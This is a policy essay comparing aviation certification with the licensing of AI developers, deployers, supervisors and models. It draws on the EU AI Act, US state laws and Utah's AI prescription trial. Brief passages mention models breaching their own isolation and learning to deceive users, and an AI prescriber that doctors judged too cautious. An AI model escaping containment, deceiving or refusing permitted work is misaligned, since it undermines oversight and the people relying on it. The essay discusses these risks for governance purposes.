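A flight-test area has a physical boundary, and nobody can shorten its distance from a city by changing a setting. A jet over the ocean needs time and fuel to reach a city, and controllers can see it coming on radar. Regulators still have to use judgment in borderline cases, and the FAA has declined to define terms such as "densely populated area" exactly.

A network stays isolated only if its settings are correct. If an engineer building the mock bank leaves in the address of one real payment system, the new model could send real money to strangers, even though every test report describes the customers as imaginary. The mistake might take a second to make, and a visiting inspector could not detect it by looking at the building or its machines.

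A model trained to find security holes may find one in its own isolation, a risk that a test aircraft doesn't pose. For this reason, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its research systems. It has also concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access and should not rely on isolation alone. A regulator could require the same kind of attack before approving a test environment, and again after every significant change to the network. A successful inspection would be valid only for the settings that the inspectors tested.

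Isolation is least useful once the developer's employees use the model for everyday work, because an agent that helps them write code, answer email and order supplies must connect to real systems, often including those of other companies. OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools, but as a model gains more access, the company depends more on the model's good behavior and on controls over what it may do. An aircraft manufacturer can use an experimental certificate to train its own pilots, but not to run an airline. A developer that relies on an unreleased model for its daily business is closer to running an airline, and a regulator would need to examine how the company manages that work.

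## The operator certificate: deployers, and developers that deploy their own models

An airline with an approved jet and qualified pilots still needs an operator certificate, which depends on how the company plans and supervises its flights and maintains its aircraft. The bank with the refund agent is in a similar position, since it runs a model that somebody else designed. But far more organizations deploy AI than operate airliners, and unlike Boeing, which does not run an airline, the leading AI developers also serve their own models to the public.

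### How an airline earns its certificate

Suppose a new company wants to fly between Chicago and Denver. eCFR's *Part 119—Certification* requires it to apply at least 90 days before it plans to start. The FAA's *Introduction to Certification* divides the process into five phases, with three "gates" between them that the applicant must pass.

The airline begins by meeting FAA officials and submitting a formal application. The FAA then carries out a design assessment of the airline's manuals and procedures rather than its jets. Inspectors compare each procedure with the wording and purpose of the rules. According to the FAA's *Completing the Certification Process*, they check whether the airline has a reliable way to manage its hazards. They don't require it to eliminate them, which would be impractical in aviation.

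The company then has to show in a performance assessment that its procedures work. It audits itself and gives the FAA the results. Inspectors check that its jets match their approved designs, talk through hypothetical emergencies with the staff, and watch any evacuation drills the rules require. The company then flies proving tests under the rules it would have to follow once certified. An airline with an excellent manual can still fail the assessment if its dispatchers don't follow the manual. The FAA issues the certificate once the company has corrected every significant problem.

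The certificate gives little more than the airline's name, base and number. The operations specifications list each jet by serial number, along with the airports, routes and kinds of flight the FAA has authorized. The airline may not use a jet or an airport that isn't listed. The FAA can change the specifications without changing the certificate. It normally gives the airline at least seven days to respond and another 30 before the change takes effect, but in an emergency the change applies the same day.

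The airline must also have a full-time director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector, according to eCFR's *§ 119.65 Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121*. If one of them leaves, the airline must tell the FAA within ten days. The FAA may accept fewer posts for a simple operation. It may also refuse a certificate if an owner or key manager helped cause another airline to lose its certificate, which makes it harder to reopen a failed airline under a new name.

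Under eCFR's *Subpart L—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, an airline that sends its jets to an outside repair shop must supervise the important work, make the shop follow the airline's manual, and send the FAA a list of its shops, updated every month. Nobody may do a required inspection of their own work. The airline must also keep checking whether its maintenance program is effective, and the FAA can order changes if it isn't.

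Finally, the airline needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, reducing the risks and checking whether the remedies work. eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* requires the airline to name an accountable executive who has the final say over its operations and controls the money and staff for them, so it can't give the title to a safety officer who has no power to spend. Employees must be able to report hazards in confidence. If the airline finds a hazard that another company could fix, it must tell that company.

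### What the bank, the developer and the cloud company would owe

Most of these requirements would make sense for a bank. It could name an executive who answers for its AI agents, give employees a confidential way to report strange refunds, and run a trial before an agent gets access to real accounts. Its operations specifications could list each agent, its model version, the tools it can reach and the limits on them. Under Part 119, an airline has one certificate for all its public flights, however many jets it adds. A bank with 50 agents could likewise have one certificate and a longer list of agents in its specifications, so it wouldn't need a new approval every time an employee rewrote an agent's instructions.

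The European Union has gone furthest in giving deployers duties of their own. Article 3 of its AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, nonprofessional activity.

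In the refund example, the developer is the provider of the general-purpose model, and the bank is the deployer of the agent. The bank is probably also the agent's provider, because it built the agent from a purchased model and offers it under its own name. If the bank had bought a finished agent from a software company, that company would normally be the provider. Article 25 can move a provider's duties to a deployer that puts its name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. Renting out machines does not by itself give a compute provider a role under the Act, but Microsoft's plan would have required compute providers to hold a license.

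Article 26 sets out deployers' main duties, but only for high-risk systems. A customer service agent that pays small refunds isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but an agent that judges customers' creditworthiness is. A bank that used the second agent would have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents and assign competent people to oversee it. Article 27 would also require the bank to assess the agent's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it, and to send the results to the authorities.

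These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Even then, the bank won't need permission to use its credit agent. A regulator may learn that the bank's procedures are inadequate only after they have hurt someone, whereas the FAA reads an airline's manuals before the airline carries any passengers.

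Aviation also has a way to decide which company is in charge when two share the work. In a wet lease, one company supplies another with an aircraft and its crew. Under Part 119, the FAA reads the contract and decides which company has operational control, based on who handles the crew, training, maintenance, dispatch, servicing and scheduling. It records its decision in both companies' operations specifications, and can specify the times and places where each has control.

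The bank's contract is rather like a wet lease. The developer supplies a working model, keeps it running and decides when to update it, while the bank decides what the agent is for and which tools it can use. A regulator that named either one the sole operator would overlook what the other controls, so it would do better to assign each duty separately.

| Duty | Who should have it? | In the refund example |
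|---|---|---|
| Set the agent's powers and enforce them | The bank | Block refunds above $200, and cap the total each customer can receive in a day |
| Staff the supervision | The bank | Make sure one employee doesn't have forty requests waiting |
| Test the model and disclose its weaknesses | The developer | Warn deployers that users can sometimes talk the model out of its instructions |
| Run the approved version | The compute provider, with the developer answering for it | Replace an outdated copy and tell the bank when the version changes |
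| Pass on newly discovered hazards | Whoever finds them | Tell the developer which wording fooled the agent, so it can warn other deployers |

In this example, the developer hired the cloud company, so the developer should supervise it much as an airline supervises a repair shop. The bank may not know which data center its requests go to. If the bank rented the machines itself to run an open-weight model, the duty to supervise the cloud company would move to the bank.

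### Too many deployers to certify

The FAA can investigate each airline because there are so few. For June 2026, 24 scheduled passenger airlines reported employment figures to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. The certificate count is higher because it also includes cargo and charter companies. The FAA's *Air Operator 14 CFR Search* lists certificated operators but gives no total. AviationDepth's *FAA-Certified Air Operators*, an undated private directory, counts 56 airlines under Part 121 and 1,820 charter and commuter operators under Part 135. *FAA Part 135 private jet charter list contains many mistakes* (Gollan, 2026) reports a similar charter figure from the FAA's own list, roughly 1,800 operators with more than 11,000 aircraft. Its title suggests that even a list of that size was hard to keep accurate.

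In 2026, about a fifth of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The country has roughly six million firms with employees, so about 1.2 million use AI. That is more than 600 for every airline and charter operator. The comparison is crude. It includes many firms that only use a chatbot to draft emails, but it leaves out the self-employed and every deployer outside the United States.

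The FAA struggles to oversee the operators it already has. Its aviation safety organization had 7,477 employees in January 2026, according to the FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* (2026), and those employees also oversee designs, factories and pilots. In Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026), a senior official in the Transportation Department's inspector general's office said the agency finds it difficult to complete all its required inspections. Fortune (2026) reported that the same office found the FAA had too few staff to monitor United Airlines' fleet effectively. An AI agency with just one official for every 100 deployers would need 12,000 officials.

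A licensing scheme for deployers would therefore have to exempt nearly all of them. Aviation does this too. Part 119 mainly covers companies that carry people or cargo for the public. Flying lessons, banner towing, aerial photography and sightseeing in hot air balloons don't require an operator certificate, though some of them are quite dangerous. A company that flies only its own staff generally comes under Part 119 only if its airplane has at least 20 passenger seats or can carry 6,000 pounds.

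The simplest threshold for AI would be the deployer's size, but this would require a certificate from a supermarket chain that uses AI to write advertisements and not from a small clinic whose agent adjusts patients' medication. The number of people affected is a better measure, although it ignores the severity of the harm, so a bad recipe counts as much as a bad prescription. The EU's list of high-risk uses reflects potential harm more closely, but lawmakers have to foresee the uses, and a general-purpose agent can move from one to another in the middle of a conversation.

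A regulator could instead look at what an agent can do without a person's approval. It might start with agents that can move large sums, change medical treatment or control a power grid. Any threshold for payments would need to apply to the total an agent can pay out, not just to each payment. The refund agent would probably stay below any sensible threshold if the bank capped that total.

Many of the deployers above the threshold, such as banks, hospitals and electric utilities, would already be licensed in some way. Adding AI conditions to those licenses would be cheaper than creating a new certificate, and the examiners would at least understand the industry. An AI agency would then need to certify only the deployers without an existing license.

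### When the designer is also the operator

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google design their models and also offer them directly to the public. Aviation once had similar companies. In the early 1930s, Boeing belonged to the United Aircraft and Transport Corporation, which also owned the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and the airlines that became United Air Lines.

This arrangement caused trouble for other airlines. When Boeing introduced its fast Model 247 in 1933, it reserved most of the early production for United. TWA, a rival, didn't want to wait and asked Douglas for an alternative. The plane Douglas designed led to the DC-3, which soon made the 247 obsolete.

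Congress ended the arrangement for a different reason. A Senate inquiry had examined how the Post Office awarded airmail contracts, and in February 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt canceled the contracts over alleged collusion. Army pilots took over the mail, and several died in crashes. The Air Mail Act, passed that June, barred companies with airmail contracts from owning, or sharing directors with, other aviation companies. Airlines could hardly survive without the mail, so United Aircraft and Transport split into an airline and two manufacturers, Boeing and a company that kept Pratt & Whitney.

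Lawmakers therefore separated aircraft manufacturers from airlines partly to protect competition, not to add a second set of safety inspectors. Separate certificates don't require separate companies. The government certificated aircraft for years while manufacturers still owned airlines, and Part 119 doesn't list building aircraft as a reason to refuse an operator certificate.

Still, separating the developer from the deployer has a safety benefit. An airline that buys a jet has its own engineers and a strong interest in finding the manufacturer's mistakes before passengers fly. When a developer sells its own chatbot directly to the public, no professional buyer checks the model first, and users asking about a rash or a tax return won't audit the developer themselves.

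Congress could force AI developers to sell their chatbots, as it forced the aviation groups apart. This would create a more independent buyer but cut the developer off from the fastest source of information about its model's faults. When Anthropic's servers gave bad answers in 2025, the company had difficulty diagnosing the problem even though it both operated the servers and understood the model. A breakup might be justified on competition grounds, but it seems to give up a lot to get safety checks.

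A regulator could get some of the benefit by issuing two certificates to one company. The developer would need design approval for the model and an operator certificate for the chatbot, with a different manager responsible for each. Airlines must already put mechanics and required inspectors in different chains of command, although the chains can meet under a senior manager who is responsible for both. This is weaker than having two companies, because the senior manager may care more about the schedule than the inspection. But the regulator could suspend the chatbot while the bank's agent continued to use the same model under the bank's limits.

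### Regulating the developer as a whole

If one company trains a model, runs it and uses it internally, a regulator might do better to examine the whole company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes this for the largest developers. The law would apply to a developer based on what kind of company it is, rather than on which models it has trained or how people use them.

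They first object to thresholds based on training compute. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more time on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but had almost certainly used too little training compute to cross the usual threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Compute is also getting harder to count. Regulators would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, the compute used to generate artificial training data, and any learning a model does after release. States could decide differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just below the threshold.

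A law could cover any model with dangerous abilities, regardless of compute, but a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do.

Some dangers don't come from a single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal the secret of a better training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine a capable agent with a weaker model that can provide dangerous information about biology, creating a risk that neither poses alone.

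Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to regulating uses of AI, though they accept that some such rules may be justified. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions such as hiring. A firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. Users also can't do much about a model that learned during training to deceive people, and it may deceive the users themselves. This argument is persuasive for deception but much less so for the bank's missing refund limit, which only the bank could have fixed.

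Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten US firms work at the frontier, which is fewer than the number of scheduled passenger airlines. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and startups would be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose specific requirements, which could range from publishing information to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

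The approach also avoids arguments about when a changed model becomes a new one, because the reporting duties would be the same either way. A covered developer could have to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, and make an extra report before any decision likely to substantially increase a model's abilities or risks.

They compare this with finance, where regulators supervise a bank as a whole because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after the manufacturer ships it. Airliners fall between the two. The design stays fairly stable, but the airline's conduct affects safety every day, so the FAA approves both the aircraft and the airline.

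One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a division would be hard to miss in an industry with so few companies. This is a good answer for US companies, though spending inside a foreign group may be harder to trace.

The more serious objection is that cheaper models may also become dangerous. If dozens of companies could train a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, a law covering only the biggest spenders would miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the most advanced developers would still need special attention, and admit they have no very good solution for the rest. They also assume that reaching the frontier will remain expensive. A company that found a much cheaper training method could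 reach it while spending $300 million a year, and a rule based on spending would exempt it until lawmakers changed the rule. A law could add a capability test for such cases, but that would bring back some of the measurement problems.

### Aviation's approvals of design organizations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency already approves design companies as well as individual designs. An applicant for an airliner's type certificate normally has to hold a design organization approval from the agency. The agency examines the company's staff, responsibilities and procedures, including how engineers other than the designers check that a design meets the requirements. An approved company can classify changes to its designs as major or minor and approve the minor ones itself.

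The FAA does something similar when it authorizes units inside manufacturers, but it is only delegating some of its own work to them. The European approval is a judgment that the company is competent to design aircraft.

Neither arrangement replaces the type certificate. Airbus has an approved design organization and still needs approval for each new airliner. A regulator that trusts a company's procedures can spend less time on small changes and more on major ones, such as a new wing. An AI regulator could similarly examine the developer's security, testing and management every year, let it make routine updates, and require a separate decision before a large increase in a model's abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach leaves room for this, since they object to using a model's properties to decide whom the law covers, not to every rule about models.

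Until 2024, FAA rules required safety management systems only of airlines under Part 121. The rules now also cover charter operators and manufacturers that hold both the type and production certificates for a product, and existing holders have until May 2027 to comply. These manufacturers must send the FAA a summary of their employees' confidential hazard reports every six months. An AI developer that deploys its own models could run one such system across training, internal use and its public chatbot, so that a warning from the customer service team would reach the people training the next model.

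### How far the state laws follow

Three American states have taken up laws aimed at large frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this kind of mixed threshold as a sensible intermediate step, but it has the disadvantage that California still has to count compute.

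Many of the duties apply to the company as a whole. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. But a developer must publish a report whenever it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one, so it must decide which changes count as substantial.

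New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Illinois's SB 315 is also aimed at large frontier developers rather than businesses like the bank.

New York comes closest to an operator certificate because it requires large developers to register with a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. But unlike an airline, which must fly proving tests before it gets its certificate, a developer can register without showing that its procedures work.

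## The pilot certificate: users, supervisors or the model itself

A certified airline can still hire a captain who flies badly, so the FAA examines each pilot as well as the company. For the bank's refund agent, a regulator could similarly examine the customer who gives the agent its task, the employee who supervises it, or the model that decides what to do. Transport regulators have faced a similar choice with drones and self-driving cars, and have moved many of the pilot's and driver's duties to companies.

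### What the FAA examines in a pilot

Suppose the captain of the Chicago flight is 45. To get her airline transport pilot certificate under Part 61, she normally needed 1,500 hours of flying. She passed a knowledge test and then a practical test, in which an examiner judged her handling of the aircraft and her decisions. She also needs a type rating for her model of jet, so she can't move from a Boeing 737 to an Airbus A320 without passing another test.

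The certificate has no expiry date, but she may use it only while she meets other conditions. At her age, a captain needs a new medical certificate every six months. She must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Her airline must check her flying at least once a year and give her simulator training or a second check in between. If she knows she is unfit to fly, she must ground herself even if her medical certificate is still valid. She will have to stop flying for the airline at 65, regardless of her skill.

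These rules make sense because pilots differ and each pilot's ability changes with age, illness and practice. They also work because a person's skills tend to go together. An examiner who watches the captain deal calmly with an engine failure can reasonably expect her to cope with some emergencies that weren't in the test.

A captain keeps her pilot certificate when she changes airlines. Losing it could end her career, so she has a strong reason to refuse if a manager asks her to fly an unsafe jet.

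### Licensing ordinary users

OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, nearly a thousand times the number of pilots in the United States. Most users want help with tasks such as writing a letter or finding a recipe. Requiring an exam would keep many people away from a useful tool and prevent very little harm. It wouldn't stop the fraudster, who understands the bank's agent well and would probably pass.

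Aviation has a lighter requirement for hobbyists. Americans who fly drones for fun must take a free online safety test, which lets them correct wrong answers until they pass. A similar test might be worthwhile for people who give an agent access to their own email or savings. It would teach them about a few risks but wouldn't screen anyone out.

A real license makes more sense for users who want a model with some safeguards switched off, such as security researchers who need working attack code. There are far fewer of them than ordinary users, and one of them could hurt a lot of strangers. A regulator would have to check their identity and purpose as well as their skill, because the main danger is deliberate misuse.

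The bank's customers are more like passengers. Nobody needs a license to ask an airline to take them to Denver.

### Licensing the people who supervise

The bank's employee fits the role of pilot better, since she can stop the agent and must approve any refund above $200. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer must assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that these people can understand its limits, override its decisions and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

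These duties serve a similar purpose to a pilot certificate, but the Act doesn't require a test, a minimum number of hours or recent practice. Each deployer therefore decides whether its own supervisors are competent.

Experiments suggest that competence is harder to achieve than the Act implies. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, they rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated only about 20% correctly, and even the most experienced managed only about 45%.

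Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in Nature Human Behaviour in 2024. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and worsen them when the AI was better, so a supervisor may add less as the system improves. But these averages don't show whether the bank needs a supervisor, because her main job is to catch rare and expensive mistakes. She could be worth her salary even if she lowered overall accuracy by rejecting a few good refunds.

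A license also doesn't ensure that a supervisor pays attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. A safety driver was behind the wheel to take over if the automated system failed, but the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her. The NTSB also criticized Uber's weak supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against their complacency. The company had recently reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If a regulator licensed the bank's employee and did nothing about the bank, the employee might similarly take the blame for a job that nobody could do well.

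For the bank's employee, the aircraft dispatcher is a closer model than the pilot. A dispatcher follows several flights from the ground, shares responsibility with the captain for planning them, and can delay or cancel a flight. Dispatchers must pass knowledge and practical tests, and they normally can't be on duty for more than ten hours at a stretch. Airlines must also have them observe flight operations for at least five hours a year. The bank's employee could likewise spend some time each year handling refunds without the agent, and the bank could limit how many requests she receives in an hour.

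Her test should measure whether she catches bad decisions. Suppose she reviews 100 refund requests a day and one in 500 is fraudulent. She will see a real fraud about once a week, which is too rarely for her to stay alert or for the bank to judge her. Airport screeners face the same problem, and X-ray machines sometimes test them by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. If the bank planted two fake frauds a day, it would have 40 results after a month of 20 working days, enough to distinguish someone who catches nine in ten from someone who catches half.

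An individual license would be excessive for an employee who approves small refunds. An operator certificate could instead require the bank to run such tests and keep the results. Individual licenses make more sense where a supervisor's mistake could kill someone, but many of those supervisors already hold a credential, such as a doctor's license or the individual certification required of operators who balance the North American power grid. Regulators could add a rating for supervising AI to these credentials, much as a type rating adds a jet to a pilot's certificate.

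### Licensing the model

When the bank's AI agent pays a $50 refund, no employee has made the decision. The model does the pilot's work and is also the main part of the machine, so the type and pilot certificates would cover the same file of weights, and one examination would cover every copy.

The most detailed plan for such a license comes from medicine. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025), published in JAMA Internal Medicine, proposed licensing clinical AI. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Newer generative systems can do many jobs. A single system may also combine one company's model, another's fine-tuning and a third's software, which makes it hard to say who is responsible.

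Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a scheme for licensing medical AI. An AI system would first take the equivalent of national board examinations for each skill its developer claimed. It would then complete a "residency", a supervised trial at an accredited health system. The license would list the tasks the system may do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow, and could withdraw permission if results were poor.

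The system would retake updated tests every year. A digital licensing board could put it on probation, order the developer to fix it, or suspend or revoke its license. The board would also publish a list of disciplined models. Ideally, a new federal body would run all this so that developers wouldn't need approval from 50 states, and the FDA would still assess systems before they reach the market. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for a system with a restricted license. As a system gained independence, liability would move to its developer.

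The residency and the list of permitted tasks are the most useful parts of the proposal. They would let a regulator increase a system's independence as evidence came in, and hospitals could discover local problems that a national exam had missed. The exam is less trustworthy for a model than for a doctor. A medical student who passes her boards can almost certainly tell when a patient has misread a question, so examiners don't have to check. A model may pass the same boards and still fail at something that simple, because its abilities aren't correlated in the way a person's are.

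Other requirements have to change in substance. A model doesn't lose skill when nobody uses it, but medical knowledge changes, and the model changes when its developer updates it. The regulator should therefore retest the model after every significant update instead of waiting for the annual exam.

Suspending a model's license is also much more disruptive than suspending a pilot's. If 300 hospitals use the same system and it makes a dangerous mistake at one, suspending the license stops it at all 300. A board might therefore delay a suspension, whereas the FAA can ground one captain without canceling many flights. The proposal partly avoids this by letting a hospital switch the system off locally. A board could also remove one task from the license, such as adjusting insulin doses, and let the system continue with the rest.

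An editorial in the same journal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, called the idea a clever thought experiment but warned that it would be difficult to define the responsible parties and find regulators with enough expertise. Defining the responsible parties is a serious problem because a model has no money to pay a fine, no career to protect and no way to hire a lawyer for an appeal. Some company has to hold the license on its behalf. The license would then work much like a type certificate with a period of supervised practice added, as in a medical residency. That may be a good thing for a regulator to issue, but it doesn't make the model a responsible professional.

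### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system renews prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, which also sells video visits with doctors. Patients verify their identity, photograph their pill bottle and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The system also checks an electronic prescription network for a newer prescription. It can then recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change the treatment or renew a controlled substance.

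Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state won't enforce certain licensing and conduct rules while the company keeps to the terms, but it hasn't licensed the system. Despite the title, the parties had signed the agreement by October 24, 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The state may end it at any time and for any reason, so Doctronic has much less protection than a pilot, who can appeal. Injured patients can still sue the company. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic had malpractice insurance covering the AI.

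The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every decision afterward. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

These numbers are small for a system that might eventually serve a whole state. If doctors found no dangerous decisions among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250, the usual approximation for 95% confidence). After 1,250 patients with none found, the limit would be 0.24%, or 240 dangerous decisions per 100,000 patients. The monthly samples could easily miss a new fault. If it affected ten renewals in a month, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>), and a 10% sample about 35% of the time.

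Under the agreement, the state also won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled, provided the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. The equivalent in aviation would be an airline listing a captain who wasn't on the flight.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. When the system declined to renew, doctors agreed 69% of the time and thought it too cautious in the rest.

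The method behind the 97% figure favors the system. In the other 3% of recommended renewals, neither doctor was willing to approve on the information the AI had gathered, and in the third phase most such renewals would go out without a doctor seeing them. The second doctor reviewed only cases where the first doctor disagreed with the system, so a case counted as a success if both had missed the same danger. All the reviewers worked with Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

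Before the trial, Doctronic had cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Its founders co-wrote the study, and treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for years.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when a user deliberately tried to trick the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

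### Doctors' objections to the trial

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and on April 20 it asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor must consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the system would have to prove itself before the next phase.

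This is a fair answer to the demand for an immediate halt, but the state should still have included the board that licenses its doctors. The board could have questioned the later phases before the state agreed to them. The two sides have since formed a working group.

Other critics focused on what the AI can't observe. A pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's system can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while a pharmacist can. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the system should need access to a patient's health record from a regular doctor. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

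Bressman (2026), lead author of the licensing proposal, called Utah's trial "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*. Like his plan, the trial includes a supervised period and a defined list of tasks. But it has no independent examination or national licensing board, and the company's own doctors produce most of the evidence.

Utah can waive only its own laws. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA had signaled it didn't plan to intervene.

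Utah approved three more trials in October, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One lets an app from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne, which Doctronic's system can't do. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app may prescribe only eight creams and gels, and that doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it. The state seems to have learned from the earlier dispute, since Nolla met the licensing board before approval and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Utah has also dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported that outside evaluators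 would help oversee the expanded program.

### Drones without pilots

The FAA has been working on a way to do without the individual pilot. Part 107, its 2016 rule for small commercial drones, makes a person with a remote pilot certificate responsible for each flight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot or a team of observers must keep the drone in view unless the FAA grants a waiver. This arrangement works for photographing a roof but not for a company with hundreds of delivery drones that steer themselves.

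In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds, compared with 55 under the older rule, Part 107. AirData, a drone software company, describes Part 107 as being for individual remote pilots and Part 108 as being for organizations.

The operating company would need a permit for lower-risk work or a certificate for larger and riskier operations. It would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility for safety, and flight coordinators to watch the drones and step in when necessary. The FAA did not propose to require pilot certificates for either job. It reasoned that they would mostly manage automated flights and seldom steer by hand, so the company should train them and be responsible for their work. The manufacturer would have to declare that the drone met accepted technical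 standards, which matters more when no pilot can make up for a bad design.

Part 108 was still not final on December 3, 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that it remained under federal review with a statutory deadline of December 7. The president's earlier deadline of February 1 had passed. According to DroneXL (2026), the main dispute was over whether a drone or a crewed plane must give way when they meet at low altitude. The proposal would give drones priority over some planes that don't broadcast their position, so the plane's pilot would have to avoid a drone she might not be able to see. The FAA sent its final version to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10, but Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that the contents weren't yet public. The final rule could therefore divide the duties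 differently from the proposal.

### Britain's replacement for the driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in 2024, and the government has aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, the government can authorize a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person watching the road. The government must also set safety principles meant to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

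Every authorized car needs an authorized self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or the company that developed the driving software. This company must be of good repute, have enough money and be able to keep the car safe throughout its life. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the regulator can investigate the company, fine it, order it to fix the fault or suspend the authorization.

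Some cars will still need a person who can take over. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge and protects her from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. She remains responsible for other things, such as insurance. The car may prompt her to take control, but it has to give her enough time, and it must be able to handle the situation safely if she doesn't respond. Once the time runs out, she is responsible for the driving again.

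For a car that can complete a journey with nobody in charge, such as a robot taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the trip and respond to problems. The passengers don't need driving licenses.

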